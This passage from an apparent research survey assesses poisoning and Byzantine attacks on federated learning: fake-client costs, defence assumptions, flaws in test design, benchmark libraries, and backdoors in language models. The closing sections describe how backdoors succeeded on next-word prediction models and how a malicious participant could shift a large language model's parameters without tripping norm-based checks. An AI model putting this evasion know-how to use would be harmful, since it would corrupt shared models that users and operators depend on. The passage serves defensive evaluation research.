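*Back to the Drawing Board* assumes there are no fake clients. It argues that a provider who cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. This is reasonable advice, but it makes safety depend on how well the provider checks devices rather than on the aggregation rule.

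Each fake client costs less, but the attacker still needs many of them. Cao and Gong's smallest successful attack on plain averaging used ten fake clients for every 1,000 genuine ones. At that ratio, an attacker would need ten million fake clients against Gboard but only 500 against an app with 50,000 users. Small systems with open registration are therefore much more exposed than the Gboard example suggests.

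Critics also object that attackers cannot see the honest updates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the deadline for its own update. This objection does not apply to PoisonedFL or XFED, which do not need other clients' updates. But the published tests of these two attacks used a far larger share of malicious clients than 0.1 per cent, so they do not answer the objection about cost.

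Many operators may not be using even the simple defences. Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine of them from industry. Only three of the 14 offer a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan. Operators can add their own rules, so the list does not show which rules they use. Four of the nine industrial platforms support secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the updates. This protects clients' privacy but prevents the server from comparing individual updates, as Krum requires.

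### How test design changes the results

Chen and colleagues built a test system, TFLlib, to measure attacks under more realistic conditions. It simulates 100 clients, 1 to 10 per cent of them malicious, and the server picks ten at random each round. Clients differ in their data, computing power and connection reliability. Malicious clients see only one another's updates. The preprint reports that attacks were less stable and depended more on the dataset than under the usual conditions, and that several lost their effect.

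But these tests also forbid malicious clients from enlarging their updates, even though the server uses plain averaging without any defence. The stated reason is that larger updates would visibly lower the model's accuracy. That makes sense for a backdoor, which has to stay hidden, but an untargeted attacker wants to lower accuracy, and enlarging updates is the simplest effective way to do it.

**Client sampling.** Random sampling usually weakens an attack, but in some rounds it selects a high proportion of malicious clients. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten each round, about one round in ten includes no malicious clients. In about one round in 40, at least half of the selected clients are malicious, which leaves about 25 rounds unprotected in a run of 1,000.

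Chen and colleagues also argue that attacks lasting several rounds are almost impossible, since a client with a 10 per cent chance of selection has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five consecutive rounds. That figure applies to a single client, but an attacker can use different clients in each round. With 10 malicious clients among 100, the chance that five consecutive rounds each include at least one of them is about 13 per cent.

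Like momentum, FLDetector relies on each client's history. Khan and colleagues point out that this makes it unsuitable for systems in which each client rarely takes part.

Some defences need to know how many clients are malicious. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) places Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and divide-and-conquer in this group, but not the median, centred clipping or SignGuard. Most tests give the server the true number, which a real server would not have.

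If the server underestimates the number of malicious clients, its average can be badly wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, but the server expects ten and trims ten values from each end. If all the malicious clients send −1,000 for a parameter, ten of those values remain among the 80 that the server averages, and they contribute −125 to the result. Yue and colleagues propose a server that switches between several defences to avoid depending on one rule. They also present an attack, Trapsetter, that lowers accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent more than earlier attacks, and they warn against treating any existing defence as secure.

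A fair comparison requires searching for the scaling factor that is most harmful against each aggregation rule, because a fixed factor may not be the most harmful one, as with ε = 10 against Krum.

**Heterogeneity.** The unavoidable error grows with the differences between clients, as Gaucher and colleagues note, so a test that gives all clients similar data is too easy for the defence. Researchers usually create differences by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions. A small parameter gives each client data mostly from a few classes, while a large one gives all clients nearly the same mix. Two papers may both call their data heterogeneous but use very different parameters.

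In about 40 per cent of the papers Khan and colleagues surveyed, clients sent one gradient per round instead of training locally for several steps. The model learns more slowly this way, which gives the attacker more rounds to do damage. In the survey's own comparison, the trimmed mean was more vulnerable with single gradients than with local training.

The accuracy reported for a defence depends on which rounds are used. If a model reaches 80 per cent accuracy in round 300 and then collapses to 10 per cent, a paper could report either figure, depending on whether it uses the best round or the last. Using the best round makes the defence look better, while accuracy in a single final round can be unusually high or low by chance. Chen and colleagues instead average the accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds and also report how much it varies.

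Overall accuracy can also hide harm to a minority of clients. A robust rule may discard honest clients with unusual data, and the model may then fail for those clients. Only 4 per cent of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed measured accuracy for individual clients.

### Shared test software

Raj P V and colleagues found in 2026 that papers still use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attack settings and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Shared software can remove some of these differences, and *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python library for this purpose. A researcher describes the whole experiment in one file, which other researchers can then run. The file includes the numbers of honest and malicious clients, the division of data, the aggregation rules, the attacks and the number of repeated runs.

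ByzFL includes ten robust aggregation rules, among them Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping. It can also apply bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing or clipping to the updates before aggregating them. Its attacks are sign flipping, label flipping, inner product manipulation and A Little Is Enough. The last two also have versions that search for the scaling factor in each round.

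Shared code also gives each named attack a fixed definition. In ByzFL's version of sign flipping, all malicious clients send the same vector, which is computed from the honest updates. Bolatov and colleagues' version works differently.

The software scores a rule by recording the highest test accuracy under each chosen attack and reporting the lowest of these figures, as Allouah and colleagues did in their tests of mixing. In an example with ten honest and two malicious clients, the trimmed mean did well against the searched version of A Little Is Enough but poorly against two other attacks.

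The score still uses the best round of each run, so it can miss a collapse late in the run. It also covers only the attacks the researcher selects, and the library described in 2025 did not include Min-Max, Min-Sum or attacks planned across rounds.

González and colleagues' software makes the usual experiment easier to repeat. The sample file in their paper trains on MNIST with ten honest clients and one to four malicious ones, so researchers who want a realistic test still have to choose settings that resemble the system they care about.

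### Language models

The main example in the debate about realistic attacks is Gboard's language model, which predicts the next word. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead tested attacks using images and shopping records, because companies keep their real training data private.

Khan and colleagues tested an attack on next-word prediction with posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers' questions. The model was a small recurrent network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the server picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds. The attack had no effect, even under plain averaging. This is weak evidence that averaging is safe, because the result more likely reflects the particular attack and how rarely the server picked a malicious client.

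Backdoors have worked on small language models. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that an earlier attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the chosen inputs, against a next-word prediction model under plain averaging. TFLlib includes two text datasets, film reviews and news articles, but the models only classify the texts.

None of these experiments tested the attacks on large language models trained or fine-tuned by participants who do not trust one another. Yue and colleagues cite a study by Han and colleagues that did compare attacks and defences on large language models.

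The results for phones may not apply to training large models, which requires each participant to have powerful hardware and so would probably involve far fewer participants. With 20 participants, one malicious member is 5 per cent of the total, or 500 times the 0.01 per cent that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false updates from phones. A larger model also allows the single-parameter attack to make a larger change. By the earlier estimate, an attacker could move one parameter of a seven-billion-parameter model by about 84,000 standard deviations before distance alone revealed it. Norm bounding would not prevent this if the malicious update's norm were no larger than an honest update's.
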